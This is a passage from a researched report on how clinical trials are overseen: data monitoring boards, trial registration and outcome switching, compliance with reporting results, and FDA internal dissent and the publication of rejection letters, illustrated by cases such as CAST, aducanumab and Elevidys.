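It is harder to say whether the board should have acted in September. The figures of 3 and 19 have an ordinary p-value of about 0.0005, and DeMets and Friedman say they would have crossed the boundary for harm. But late reports from the sites raised the September count to 10 on placebo and 22 on the drugs, with a p-value of about 0.03, which would not have crossed it. If the board had stopped the trial at once, these reports would have weakened the evidence for its decision, and doctors might have gone on prescribing the drugs. Yet while the board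 waited from September to the April review, at least 11 more patients on the drugs died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest.

The board let the study of moricizine continue because the few results so far slightly favoured the drug, but it had the investigators change the design. In the original trial, every patient first took an active drug for a short period, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed were randomised, so nobody could tell whether the first doses were dangerous. After the redesign, some patients took a placebo during the first two weeks. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and three on placebo had died suddenly during those two weeks, and the board recommended stopping that study too.

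Doctors were angry that they had learned of the 1989 results from newspapers and television while frightened patients were calling them. The scientific report did not appear until August, so for more than three months doctors had to rely on the board's conclusions. Maloney thought the NHLBI had a case for announcing the results quickly, because telling doctors first would have taken months and more patients might have died.

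### AstraZeneca's vaccine announcement

In March 2021 a monitoring board objected to AstraZeneca's public statement about a US trial of its COVID-19 vaccine. The company had announced on 22 March that the vaccine was 79% effective, meaning symptomatic illness was 79% less common among vaccinated people than in the placebo group. The figure came from an interim analysis of 32,449 participants and 141 cases, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*.

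That night the trial's monitoring board wrote to the company and to federal officials. The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* quotes the board's complaint that the company had released old figures when newer ones were available. The board put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AstraZeneca misrepresented COVID-19 vaccine data, oversight panel says*. Early the next morning the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), another part of NIH, made the concern public, and The Washington Post obtained the letter.

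AstraZeneca replied that the 79% came from an interim analysis it had specified in advance (The Pharma Letter's *US concerns on new COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca data*, 2021). On 25 March it published the trial's primary analysis, which gave 76% (Science News' *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine holds up in an updated analysis of trial data*, 2021).

The primary analysis put the vaccine's efficacy at 76%, below the company's first figure of 79% but above the board's range. Few people would have made a different decision about the vaccine because of that three-point difference. The board's complaint was still fair, because a company that can choose which planned analysis to announce can pick the one that looks best. The board caught the problem within a day because it had seen the newer data. Its letter mattered because it went to government officials who were willing to speak publicly. In an ordinary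 company trial, the committee reports to the sponsor, so its complaint would have gone to the company that made the claim.

### Pressure on committees

Government sponsors can interfere too. The NHLBI ran the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large trials that included hormone therapy. Drawing on Janet Wittes and colleagues' published account of the monitoring, Ellenberg says the institute's staff saw the interim data, joined the board's discussions and refused to let it deliberate without them. At times they pressed the board on what to recommend. Many of the outside experts who serve on such boards depend on NIH for research grants.

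The NHLBI did not see this as improper. Ellenberg cites a 2009 paper on its procedures, which explained that when the institute was unhappy with a board's recommendation, it worked with the board to revise it into one the institute could accept. She argues that this undermines the whole idea of independent advice. The NHLBI later agreed to let boards meet without its staff, and NIAID barred staff with any scientific role in a trial from monitoring it.

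The board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) had a similar arrangement. The trial's sponsor, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, saw the results by treatment group on 13 February 1989, more than two weeks before the board did. The institute helped raise the alarm, but the FDA now advises that sponsors should not normally see such results.

In company-sponsored trials, the usual worry is that committee members have financial ties to the sponsor. The chair of the committee for VIGOR, Merck's Vioxx trial, had substantial ties to the company. Those ties may not have affected the chair's judgment, but as Ellenberg notes, nobody can rule it out.

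Committee members may also worry about lawsuits. Companies often agree to cover members' legal costs, but the company's lawyers would then defend both the member and the company, whose interests may differ. Ellenberg could not cite any cases because the ones her colleagues had worked on all ended in confidential settlements.

### The FDA's rules and their critics

FDA regulations require a monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. Otherwise the agency relies on nonbinding guidance. It issued the current version in 2006 and published a draft replacement in February 2024. The draft was still not final at the end of July 2026, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) by Advarra, a company that runs such committees for sponsors.

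According to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), the main change in the draft is that the FDA insists more strongly that committees see data on benefit as well as harm. A rise in side effects may be acceptable if a drug is saving lives, and a committee that sees only side effects cannot tell whether it is. The FDA also recommends that sponsors inform it of every committee recommendation related to a drug's safety, even when the side effects involved are not serious. That would make it harder for a sponsor to hide a warning.

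*Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) summarises industry responses to the draft guidance. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies in the United States, said there were too few qualified people for strict conflict-of-interest rules. Samsung Bioepis, a Korean drug company, made a similar point about rare diseases. Regeneron and AdvaMed, which represents device makers, objected to a passage that seemed to bar people reviewing safety data from seeing results on benefit. That passage contradicts the rest of the draft.

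PhRMA also wanted the FDA to confirm that a sponsor need not tighten its final significance test just because the committee saw data on benefit while weighing risks. This is reasonable if the committee would never stop the trial for success at those reviews, because a look at the data adds false positives only if it can lead to a claim of success. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation complained that the draft had dropped the 2006 guidance's advice on including patients.

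Statisticians have mainly argued about who should prepare the closed reports. An outside statistician cannot leak results to the sponsor's team as easily, but may know the trial less well and explain it badly to the committee. Alternatively, the trial's own statistician can prepare the reports, and someone who hasn't seen them can be brought in if the sponsor wants to change the design. Ellenberg thought in 2012 that opinion was settling on the outside statistician, provided that person knows the trial well.

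### How much the cases prove

The evidence that committees work comes mostly from case reports, often written by people who took part. DeMets and Friedman's account of CAST comes from a casebook of such reports, and *Inside the Mind of the DMC* (Ge, Hamasaki and Evans, 2025) also uses case studies to show the choices committees face. These accounts explain well how committees reason, but they are poor evidence of how often committees decide correctly, because members are more likely to write about memorable decisions than about warning signs they missed. CTTI urges members to publish instructive cases where their confidentiality agreements allow it.

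A consultant named Seltzer told CenterWatch that an analysis of monitoring committees' effect on trials had found them worth their cost, mainly because they spotted problems early enough to save trials from cancellation. Seltzer, who works in the business, admitted to feeling awkward about the result and worried that some sponsors appoint committees for "the optics". Saving a trial from cancellation benefits the sponsor, but it isn't a measure of how many patients a committee protected.

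The FDA could run a better test by choosing completed trials at random and giving the same interim data to a second committee that does not know what the first advised. The agency can request the minutes and interim datasets of completed trials, and it recommends that sponsors archive the data. The test would measure how often two groups of experts agree, and comparing their advice with the final results would show which warnings the first committee missed.

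## Trial registration and analysis plans fixed in advance

A monitoring committee agrees on its stopping boundary before it sees any results, so that it cannot fit the boundary to the data. The people who run a trial face the same temptation to let the data shape what they report. To guard against this, they can record in advance what they will measure and how they will analyse it, so that others can compare the record with the published results.

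### What the two documents fix

A sponsor should file a registry entry, a dated public record of the trial, before the first patient enrols. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, an entry lists the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations, and primary and secondary outcomes. The registry keeps earlier versions, so readers can see what the sponsor changed and when.

A prespecified statistical analysis plan specifies which patients to count, how to treat dropouts, which tests to run, which subgroups to examine and how to adjust for testing several outcomes. Researchers in other fields have adopted the practice, including the team that ran one uplift trial of AI help with laboratory biology.

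In the hypothetical trial of 400 patients, leaving out the dropouts gave a p-value of 0.04, and counting them as failures gave 0.31. Both analyses used the same outcome, so both would match the registry entry. Only an analysis plan written beforehand could show which one the sponsor had intended.

| Error | How a reader can find it | What hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Vanished trial | The trial ended long ago, but its registry entry has no results and no article exists | The sponsor never registered the trial |
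| Switched outcome | The main outcome in the article differs from the one in the entry | The entry is vague, or the sponsor filed it after seeing results |
| Analysis chosen after the fact | The method in the article differs from the one in the plan | The plan is secret, or its authors had already seen results |

A useless drug tested on ten independent outcomes has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one significant result. Half of these false positives would favour the placebo, but the chance of at least one favouring the drug is still 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). That chance falls to 2.5% if the sponsor has to name a single primary outcome in advance. A sponsor that wants to claim success on any of the ten can instead require a p-value below 0.005 for each, which lowers the overall chance of a false positive to about 5%.

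Real outcomes overlap (a patient who sleeps better may also score better on a depression scale), so the true chance is usually below 40%. But a vague entry can cover many outcomes. A sponsor that registers "improvement in depression" could use any of three rating scales, measure at six or eight weeks, and report either the average change or the share of patients who responded. It could then present any of the 12 possible results as the planned one.

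### How registration became compulsory

In 1997, Congress ordered a public registry for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but many sponsors did not register their trials. In *Beyond Trial Registration*, Sim and Detmer (2005) noted that compliance was incomplete even where the law required registration, and cited withheld results on paroxetine and Vioxx as reasons to go beyond registration.

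Journal editors had more influence, because companies want articles in prestigious journals to show doctors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that from 2005 its journals would publish a new trial only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling patients.

Neither step required anyone to post results. Congress added that requirement in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The law covers most trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, except Phase 1 trials and small feasibility studies of devices. The sponsor, or an investigator it names, must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Summary results are due within 12 months of the primary completion date, when investigators collect the last measurement of the primary outcome. Under regulations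 that took effect in January 2017, sponsors must also post the protocol and analysis plan with the results. Most studies in the registry still fall outside the law. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) counts more than 500,000 studies there, including observational and behavioural research that the FDA has no authority to regulate.

Europe's first trial database, EudraCT, followed a 2001 directive and opened in 2004 for regulators. The public could search a version of it from 2011 (DeVito 2022, *Trends and variation in data*). A new regulation has applied to trials since January 2022, with a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). Sponsors have had to use CTIS for all new trials since January 2023, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. They must post a summary of the results, with a version for lay readers,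 within a year of the trial's end.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, offer the best-known evidence that registration changes results. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had funded since 1970. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

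Unpublished trials can't explain much of this fall, because investigators publish nearly all trials of this size, but switched outcomes might. Seven of the 30 early articles did not name a primary outcome, while all 25 later ones did. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some measure of heart disease other than the primary outcome. If their investigators could have presented that measure as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials would have reported a success, about the same share as before 2000.

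The timing fits the explanation less well. Kaplan and Irvin call the later trials preregistered, but they mean registered before publication. By their list, 18 of the 25 had begun before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so the investigators could not have used it to fix their outcomes at the start. Registering midway could still have held them to their choice of outcomes, but only if the results were still blinded.

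What the trials measured also changed. Of the 30 earlier trials, 16 used a stand-in for illness, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, and ten of those succeeded. Only four of the later trials used a stand-in. The other 21 counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder for a drug to change. This doesn't fully explain the drop in successes either, because among trials that counted such events, successes fell from seven in 14 to one in 21.

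Kaplan and Irvin considered several other causes. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which if anything should have produced more successes. They also doubted that the supply of good drugs had run out, because the FDA had already approved all the treatments tested. That argument is weak, since approval for one use is little evidence that a drug works for another. The Women's Health Initiative, for example, tested whether hormones that doctors prescribed for menopausal symptoms would prevent heart disease.

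Two other explanations remain possible. Routine heart care had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add, and the NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the fall. A more direct test would be to find the original protocols of the 17 early successes and check whether the investigators had planned the outcomes they published. If most had, registration would explain little of the change.

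The same uncertainty applies to the improved reporting of antidepressant trials, because registration and lawsuits came at about the same time. I would give registration some credit in both cases, though the size of its effect is unknown, because the 12 trials with a significant secondary result show how easily investigators could have found a success to report.

### Switched outcomes in leading journals

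If registration stopped investigators from switching outcomes, articles published after 2005 should match their registry entries. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, the team looked for a protocol dated before the start and, if they found none, used the registry entry from that time. They then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome. If the article declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, because investigators often have good reasons to change their plans. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check.

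Undeclared changes were common:

| | Planned | Correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes | 97 | 74 (76%) |
| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 450 (55%) |

The articles also contained 365 new outcomes that the investigators did not identify as new, an average of more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy.

The 87% figure overstates the problem, because a single undeclared secondary outcome was enough to include a trial. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome, which is more serious. The team did not judge whether the changes made treatments look better, but it cited an earlier review of eight studies that had examined this question, in which switching favoured significant results in about half the trials.

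Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *The Lancet* published 16 of the 20 letters it received, after an average of 150 days, while *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the letters they received. Editors at *The New England Journal of Medicine* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that asks authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

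Readers or editors could have found most of these discrepancies by checking the registry entry. Registration makes a switch visible, but someone still has to spend hours on the comparison and have the power to correct the article. A drug regulator has both the staff and the power, at least for trials in an application.

### How many trials report their results

Finding an unreported trial takes less work, since a computer can compare due dates with posted results. DeVito and Goldacre did this for the US registry in January 2021, in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*. Of 8,863 trials due to report, 68.8% had posted results, and 39.5% had done so on time. Compliance was higher for registration, with 88.4% of trials registered by the legal deadline. Half of the trials registered late missed that deadline by more than 111 days, which in a short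 trial is enough time to see results before registering.

Many of the missing results probably come from disorganisation rather than concealment, though they leave a gap in the evidence either way. Sponsors with more than about 1,000 registered trials reported 66.5% of theirs on time, while those with 11 or fewer reported 19.4%. Companies reported 45% on time, compared with 35% for other sponsors, mostly universities and hospitals. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found registry results for only 46% of 1,091 trials that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017, though the law did not cover all of them.

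Little seems to have changed since 2021. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry, close to the 31% that DeVito and Goldacre had found. The comparison is rough because, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out, the agency did not say what period it had examined or how many of the trials were of drugs.

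The FDA had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, although the reminders also went to publicly funded researchers. If a sponsor ignores a reminder, the agency can send a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, and after 30 days seek fines. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* gives the current maximum as $15,107 a day.

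The FDA has never collected such a fine, as far as its own records show. By July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no penalties against the recipients. In October the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, had petitioned for tougher enforcement. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to impose fines, citing its discretion.

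About half of trials in Europe miss the deadline for posting results. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* covers the first 234 trials due to report in CTIS. Sponsors posted results on time for 116 and late for 20, and provided no substantive results for the other 98. Documents posted on time were not always informative. Bruckner's team found 47 supposed results documents that left out the number of participants, the data on a primary outcome, or both. Sponsors could apparently upload any PDF because regulators did not check the contents.

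According to Health Action International's *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe* (2022), national regulators in seven large EU countries can fine sponsors up to €250,000, but only over trials launched after January 2022. Bruckner had yet to see a national regulator impose a fine. The regulators promised automatic emails to sponsors, better monitoring and regular public figures on how many trials have results in EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026).

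Reminders can work without fines if a regulator follows up on each trial with missing results. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that after the Belgian regulator contacted sponsors, results appeared for 45% of 577 overdue trials. Denmark's regulator pressed the sponsors of about 300 trials, and around 230 have now reported. Neither country had a comparison group, so some of these sponsors might have posted anyway. Lobbying by outsiders has had less success. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) found that compliance among 39 sponsors it had lobbied rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months.

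### Plans that only the regulator can see

The FDA usually sees a trial's protocol before the public does. Sponsors often send the analysis plan too, before they unblind the results, and they can ask the agency to agree in writing to the design of a Phase 3 trial. The FDA may keep all of this confidential, but the plan is dated, so the agency's reviewers can still check the application against it.

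The public usually cannot see a trial's required documents until its results are posted. In the 2021 audit, 99% of trials with full results in the registry had supplied the documents or declared that there was no analysis plan. Only 107 (3%) of the 3,414 overdue trials with no results had any documents, so outsiders have the least information about trials that go unreported.

A privately filed plan can settle some disputes years later. GSK never produced the plan that was supposed to have named the four favourable outcomes in Study 329. If a regulator had held a dated copy, the researchers who reanalysed the trial could have asked the regulator whether the plan named those outcomes, even if the rest of it stayed secret.

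Confidential filing doesn't constrain the regulator in the same way. The FDA reanalysed the iloperidone trials after seeing the results, but it published its reviews only after approving the drug, so outsiders could not object beforehand that the decisive analysis was new.

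## Published reviews, rejection letters and recorded dissent

The FDA publishes its reviews after approving a drug, which is too late to stop a questionable analysis but lets outsiders see how the agency reached its decision and who inside it disagreed. The agency published nothing comparable for rejected drugs until 2025, and it has since paused those releases, resumed them and apparently paused them again.

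### What the FDA publishes on approval

The 2007 law that required sponsors to post trial results also required the FDA to post its action packages, the agency's files on the applications it approves. Wicks and Butler (2025) explain in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that if a drug has a new active ingredient, the FDA must post the package within 30 days of approval. For other drugs, the 30 days begin with the third Freedom of Information request.

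Congress required the package to include a summary review that describes disputes within the review team, or between the team and the sponsor, and how the agency resolved them. Officials who reject the team's conclusions must explain why. Once a reviewer has finished a scientific review, neither the reviewer nor a manager may alter it.

The FDA often blacks out manufacturing methods, formulations and the sponsor's future plans before posting its reviews, but leaves most of the clinical and statistical argument readable. It sometimes posts the review packages late. In 2025 the agency laid off staff who prepared them, and Wicks and Butler found that some packages were still missing after some of those staff had returned.

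A reader can trace a disagreement through these documents:

| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Reviews by physicians, statisticians and other specialists | Each reviewer's recommendation and the analysis behind it |
| Summary review | Which disagreements remained and how the agency resolved them |
| Decision memo | Which objections the deciding official accepted or rejected, and why |
| Appeal documents | Whether a member of staff contested the decision formally |
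| Earlier complete response letters | Why the FDA first refused the drug, and what the sponsor changed |

The dates in the file can also show whether a deciding official decided on approval before the specialists finished their reviews, in which case those reviews may have had little influence. The file is less useful for disagreements resolved in conversation, since a reviewer who gave way in a meeting may have written down only the final view.

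### How staff can contest a decision

FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025) describes how the agency's drug centre, which reviews most medicines, makes decisions. Each decision has one designated official, who seeks "alignment" among the specialists, meaning that all of them will support the decision, even those who recommended something else. An official who rejects a discipline's advice must explain why and leave time for an appeal.

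Staff who dispute a decision are supposed to try informal discussion first. To appeal formally, they write a dispute statement, which goes into the permanent file and which nobody may change or remove. They can rely only on material that the official who made the decision had a chance to consider. A new analysis of old data counts as new information, so it goes back to that official first. If there is no new information, the next manager up decides the appeal and becomes responsible for signing the decision on the drug. Staff can continue up to the centre's director, or go directly to the director and a special panel.

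They can then appeal to the Commissioner, who heads the agency, under a procedure that the FDA (2009) introduced for all its centres. A board chaired by the agency's chief scientist checks whether the centre followed its procedures, considered all the relevant evidence and gave the objector a hearing. Board members from the centre involved step aside. The Commissioner then decides whether to send the dispute back. This appeal examines how the centre reached its decision more than whether the drug works.

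Work on the application normally continues during an appeal. The centre's director can postpone the decision, which may be the director's own, if the dispute involves a significant risk to public health and waiting would do no harm. Both policies forbid retaliation, though the drug centre acknowledges that staff may be reluctant to contradict their leaders.

According to the FDA, the centre that reviews vaccines and gene therapies has a similar procedure, and its director has 30 days to rule. Sponsors appeal through a separate FDA process.

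### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and most lose the ability to walk by their early teens. Sarepta developed eteplirsen to help about 13% of them make a shortened form of the protein. The main evidence for the drug came from 12 boys. Four took a placebo for 24 weeks before switching to the drug, and Sarepta compared all 12 boys' walking over several years with that of untreated boys from patient registries.

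The FDA's reviewers and Ellis Unger, who headed the office above them, thought this comparison could not show a benefit, because walking tests depend on effort and encouragement and the untreated boys may have differed from the start. They also doubted the dystrophin results. A 2013 journal article had reported that muscle fibres containing dystrophin reached about 47% of normal. When the FDA insisted on more reliable measurements, the treated boys averaged 0.93% of the normal amount of protein after 180 weeks. The two measures differ, since a fibre with only a trace of dystrophin can count as positive. But boys with less than about 3% of the normal amount usually have typical Duchenne disease.

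Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, approved eteplirsen anyway. She used accelerated approval, which allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The sponsor then has to run a trial to confirm the benefit. Woodcock accepted that the increase in dystrophin was tiny, but argued that nobody had established a minimum useful amount and that the law allowed flexibility for a fatal disease.

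Unger appealed, calling the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo". Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist and chair of the board, also thought the evidence was inadequate. She recorded that Woodcock had told the board Sarepta needed capital, which has no bearing on whether the drug works. The Commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgement, and the FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016. Califf also called for the 2013 article to be retracted, but the journal did not retract it.

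Later evidence gives Woodcock little support, though it does not settle the dispute. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018. Sarepta missed the FDA's 2021 deadline for a confirmatory trial, and by late 2025 no randomised trial had shown that eteplirsen slowed the disease. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that two similar drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, had missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial. Company-funded studies have suggested that boys on eteplirsen decline more slowly than untreated boys, but these studies have the same weakness as the original comparison.

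### Aducanumab

Reviewers were split over aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, which clears the protein amyloid from the brain. Biogen ran two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients each. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. In the full data, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 on an 18-point scale (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

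The FDA's clinical reviewer was persuaded by EMERGE and thought ENGAGE's conflicting result could be explained, for example by too few patients having received the full dose for long enough. The statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, thought the two trials contradicted each other and that Biogen needed to run a third. In November 2020, ten of the 11 advisory committee members voted that the evidence was insufficient, and one was uncertain.

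In June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval, on the grounds that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease. Patrizia Cavazzoni, by then the drug centre's director, supported the decision over the statisticians' objections. The statisticians had an obvious objection to the amyloid argument, because aducanumab had also cleared amyloid in ENGAGE, though somewhat less, without slowing patients' decline. FDA officials had told the advisory committee that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate, so its members had never debated the argument on which approval rested. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

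Later trials of other drugs gave the officials' theory some support. Lecanemab, which also clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial published in 2022, and donanemab slowed decline in a trial reported in 2023. Those results make it more plausible that aducanumab worked in EMERGE, but they can't show that it did. Biogen dropped aducanumab in January 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial early.

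### Elevidys

Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, is a one-time gene therapy that makes muscles produce a shortened form of the protein dystrophin. Peter Marks, who directed the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, first overruled his reviewers on it in June 2023, granting accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could walk.

Sarepta then reported a randomised trial in 125 boys aged four to seven. After a year, those on Elevidys had gained 0.65 points more than those on placebo on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The Elevidys group did better on some secondary outcomes, such as the time they took to stand up from the floor. Sarepta asked the FDA to extend approval to older boys, including those who could no longer walk.

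The reviewers and two senior managers, Nicole Verdun and Lola Fashoyin-Aje, recommended refusal. The trial had failed on its primary outcome, so under its analysis plan favourable secondary results could not count as proof. Sarepta also had no controlled evidence of benefit in boys who couldn't walk. Marks replied that the secondary results consistently favoured the drug and that the disease was severe and irreversible. In June 2024 he granted full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who couldn't.

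In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving the drug. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipments in July, the same month that European regulators recommended against approving the drug. The FDA then let Sarepta resume supplying patients who could walk, and in November it restricted the drug to them and added a boxed warning about liver injury. The FDA's reviewers had objected mainly to the lack of evidence that the drug worked, so they had not exactly predicted these deaths. But if the FDA had followed their advice, the two teenagers would probably not have received the drug outside a trial.

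### What recorded dissent changed

Recorded dissent did not stop any of these approvals. Its main effect was to give people outside the FDA better evidence. Doctors and insurers could read that boys on eteplirsen had about 1% of normal dystrophin, whereas the journal article had given a figure of 47%. Within weeks Anthem, a large insurer, said it would not pay for the drug. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, largely limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in trials. Payers might have reached the same conclusions from the trial results alone, so these decisions can be only partly credited to the memos.

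After aducanumab, Congress also gave the FDA the power, at the end of 2022, to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This addresses sponsors' delays in running those trials, but an official can still accept a weak surrogate endpoint over the reviewers' objections.

Despite Unger's appeal, the agency approved three more Duchenne drugs between 2019 and 2021 based on small increases in the protein dystrophin. One was golodirsen, which Unger had refused in August 2019 because of infections and possible kidney damage. Sarepta appealed, a more senior official reversed the refusal, and the FDA approved golodirsen that December. Sarepta had announced both concerns in August, but the public could not read the refusal letter until the agency posted the approval package.

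The FDA publishes internal reviews only for drugs it approves, which is partly why these cases all involve officials who approved a drug against advice. If managers reject a drug that the reviewers wanted to approve, the public cannot read the reviewers' reasons. Complete response letters don't include those reasons either, because each letter gives only the agency's final position.

### The release of rejection letters

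The FDA has considered publishing its rejection letters before. In Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response*, Josh Morrison of 1Day Sooner, a group that represents volunteers in medical research, writes that an FDA task force proposed it in 2010. Drug companies objected and the agency did nothing. Scott Gottlieb, a later Commissioner, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but then decided against it.

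On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters from 2020 to 2024, citing its earlier finding that sponsors' announcements left out most of the agency's concerns. The Commissioner, Marty Makary, called the release "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler were unimpressed, because the drugs had all since been approved and most of the letters were already in the drugs' action packages. The release made the letters easier to search but gave little new information about rejected drugs.

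In September, the FDA made a bigger change by releasing 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish new ones promptly. Wicks and Butler (2025) noted in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the public had never had access to such letters. The FDA left most of the clinical and statistical criticism readable and blacked out most of the manufacturing material.

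On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for an unnamed drug company, filed a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone can make to the FDA. The agency then stopped releasing rejection letters for unapproved drugs. The government did not confirm the pause until July, when a spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that it was temporary. Days later, on 10 July, the FDA posted more letters. Fierce Biotech (2026) counted 14, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) reported 16.

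In October, the FDA repeated its commitment to openness about rejections in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). But on 12 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* what looked like another pause in disclosing rejection letters, along with the shelving of a priority voucher scheme. Makary, the disclosure policy's main advocate, had left by July.

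### The unfinished rule

The FDA has tried to give the policy a firmer legal basis. In April 2026 Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to release information from the letters. The agency also planned a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential.

Fierce Biotech described this rule as already proposed, but in July the FDA had only listed it among the rules it intended to propose. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, gives the target date as October 2026 and warns that agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. In late October Morrison still described the legal status of the releases as unsettled. A published proposal would not change the law by itself, since the agency normally has to take public comments and issue a final rule.

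### The case against early release

The main obstacle is the FDA's rule against revealing that an unapproved application exists unless the sponsor has done so. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) summarises the petition's evidence that the agency has broken this rule. Of 127 letters on unapproved applications, at least 36 (28%) concerned applications that nobody had publicly disclosed. The petition also says that the FDA removed no substantive criticism from almost half of the letters, and that four included detailed clinical information useful to competitors.

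The petition argues that the releases also break the Freedom of Information Act and the Trade Secrets Act. It adds that the agency violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, by reversing decades of practice without adequately explaining why or considering companies that had relied on that practice. Other lawyers had raised similar objections, including Rachel Turow of the law firm Skadden, who told RAPS in 2025 that the policy strayed so far from the regulations that it invited litigation.

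The company's immediate aim was to get the same chance to object, and the same few days to go to court, that companies get before the FDA releases their records in response to a request. Its petition also argues that the agency should stop publishing the letters. Dickos and Butler, who had predicted a legal challenge, think the FDA would be irresponsible to ignore these arguments. They doubt the petition's claim that advance notice would save the agency work, because staff would have to prepare the redactions and then negotiate over them.

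Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told a conference in June 2026 that the releases were unlawful, and RAPS's *Expert* reported a further concern that they could hinder discussion between the agency and sponsors. A reviewer who expects investors to read a letter might write it more cautiously, and a sponsor might hesitate to ask for detailed criticism in writing. Sponsors still have to submit their data to win approval, so publication threatens the exchange of advice more than the supply of evidence. The FDA could test whether reviewers have become more guarded by checking whether the unredacted letters it wrote after September 2025 contain fewer specific criticisms and less advice on fixing problems than earlier ones.

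### The case for publishing rejections

Other developers can avoid repeating a failed design if they know why it failed. Copenhagen researcher Gabriela Lenarczyk made this argument to Craven (2026) in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, calling rejections "a source of regulatory knowledge". Without the rejection letters, a company planning a similar trial has to rely on the rejected sponsor's account. A repeated mistake can also expose another group of trial volunteers to risk without producing a usable result.

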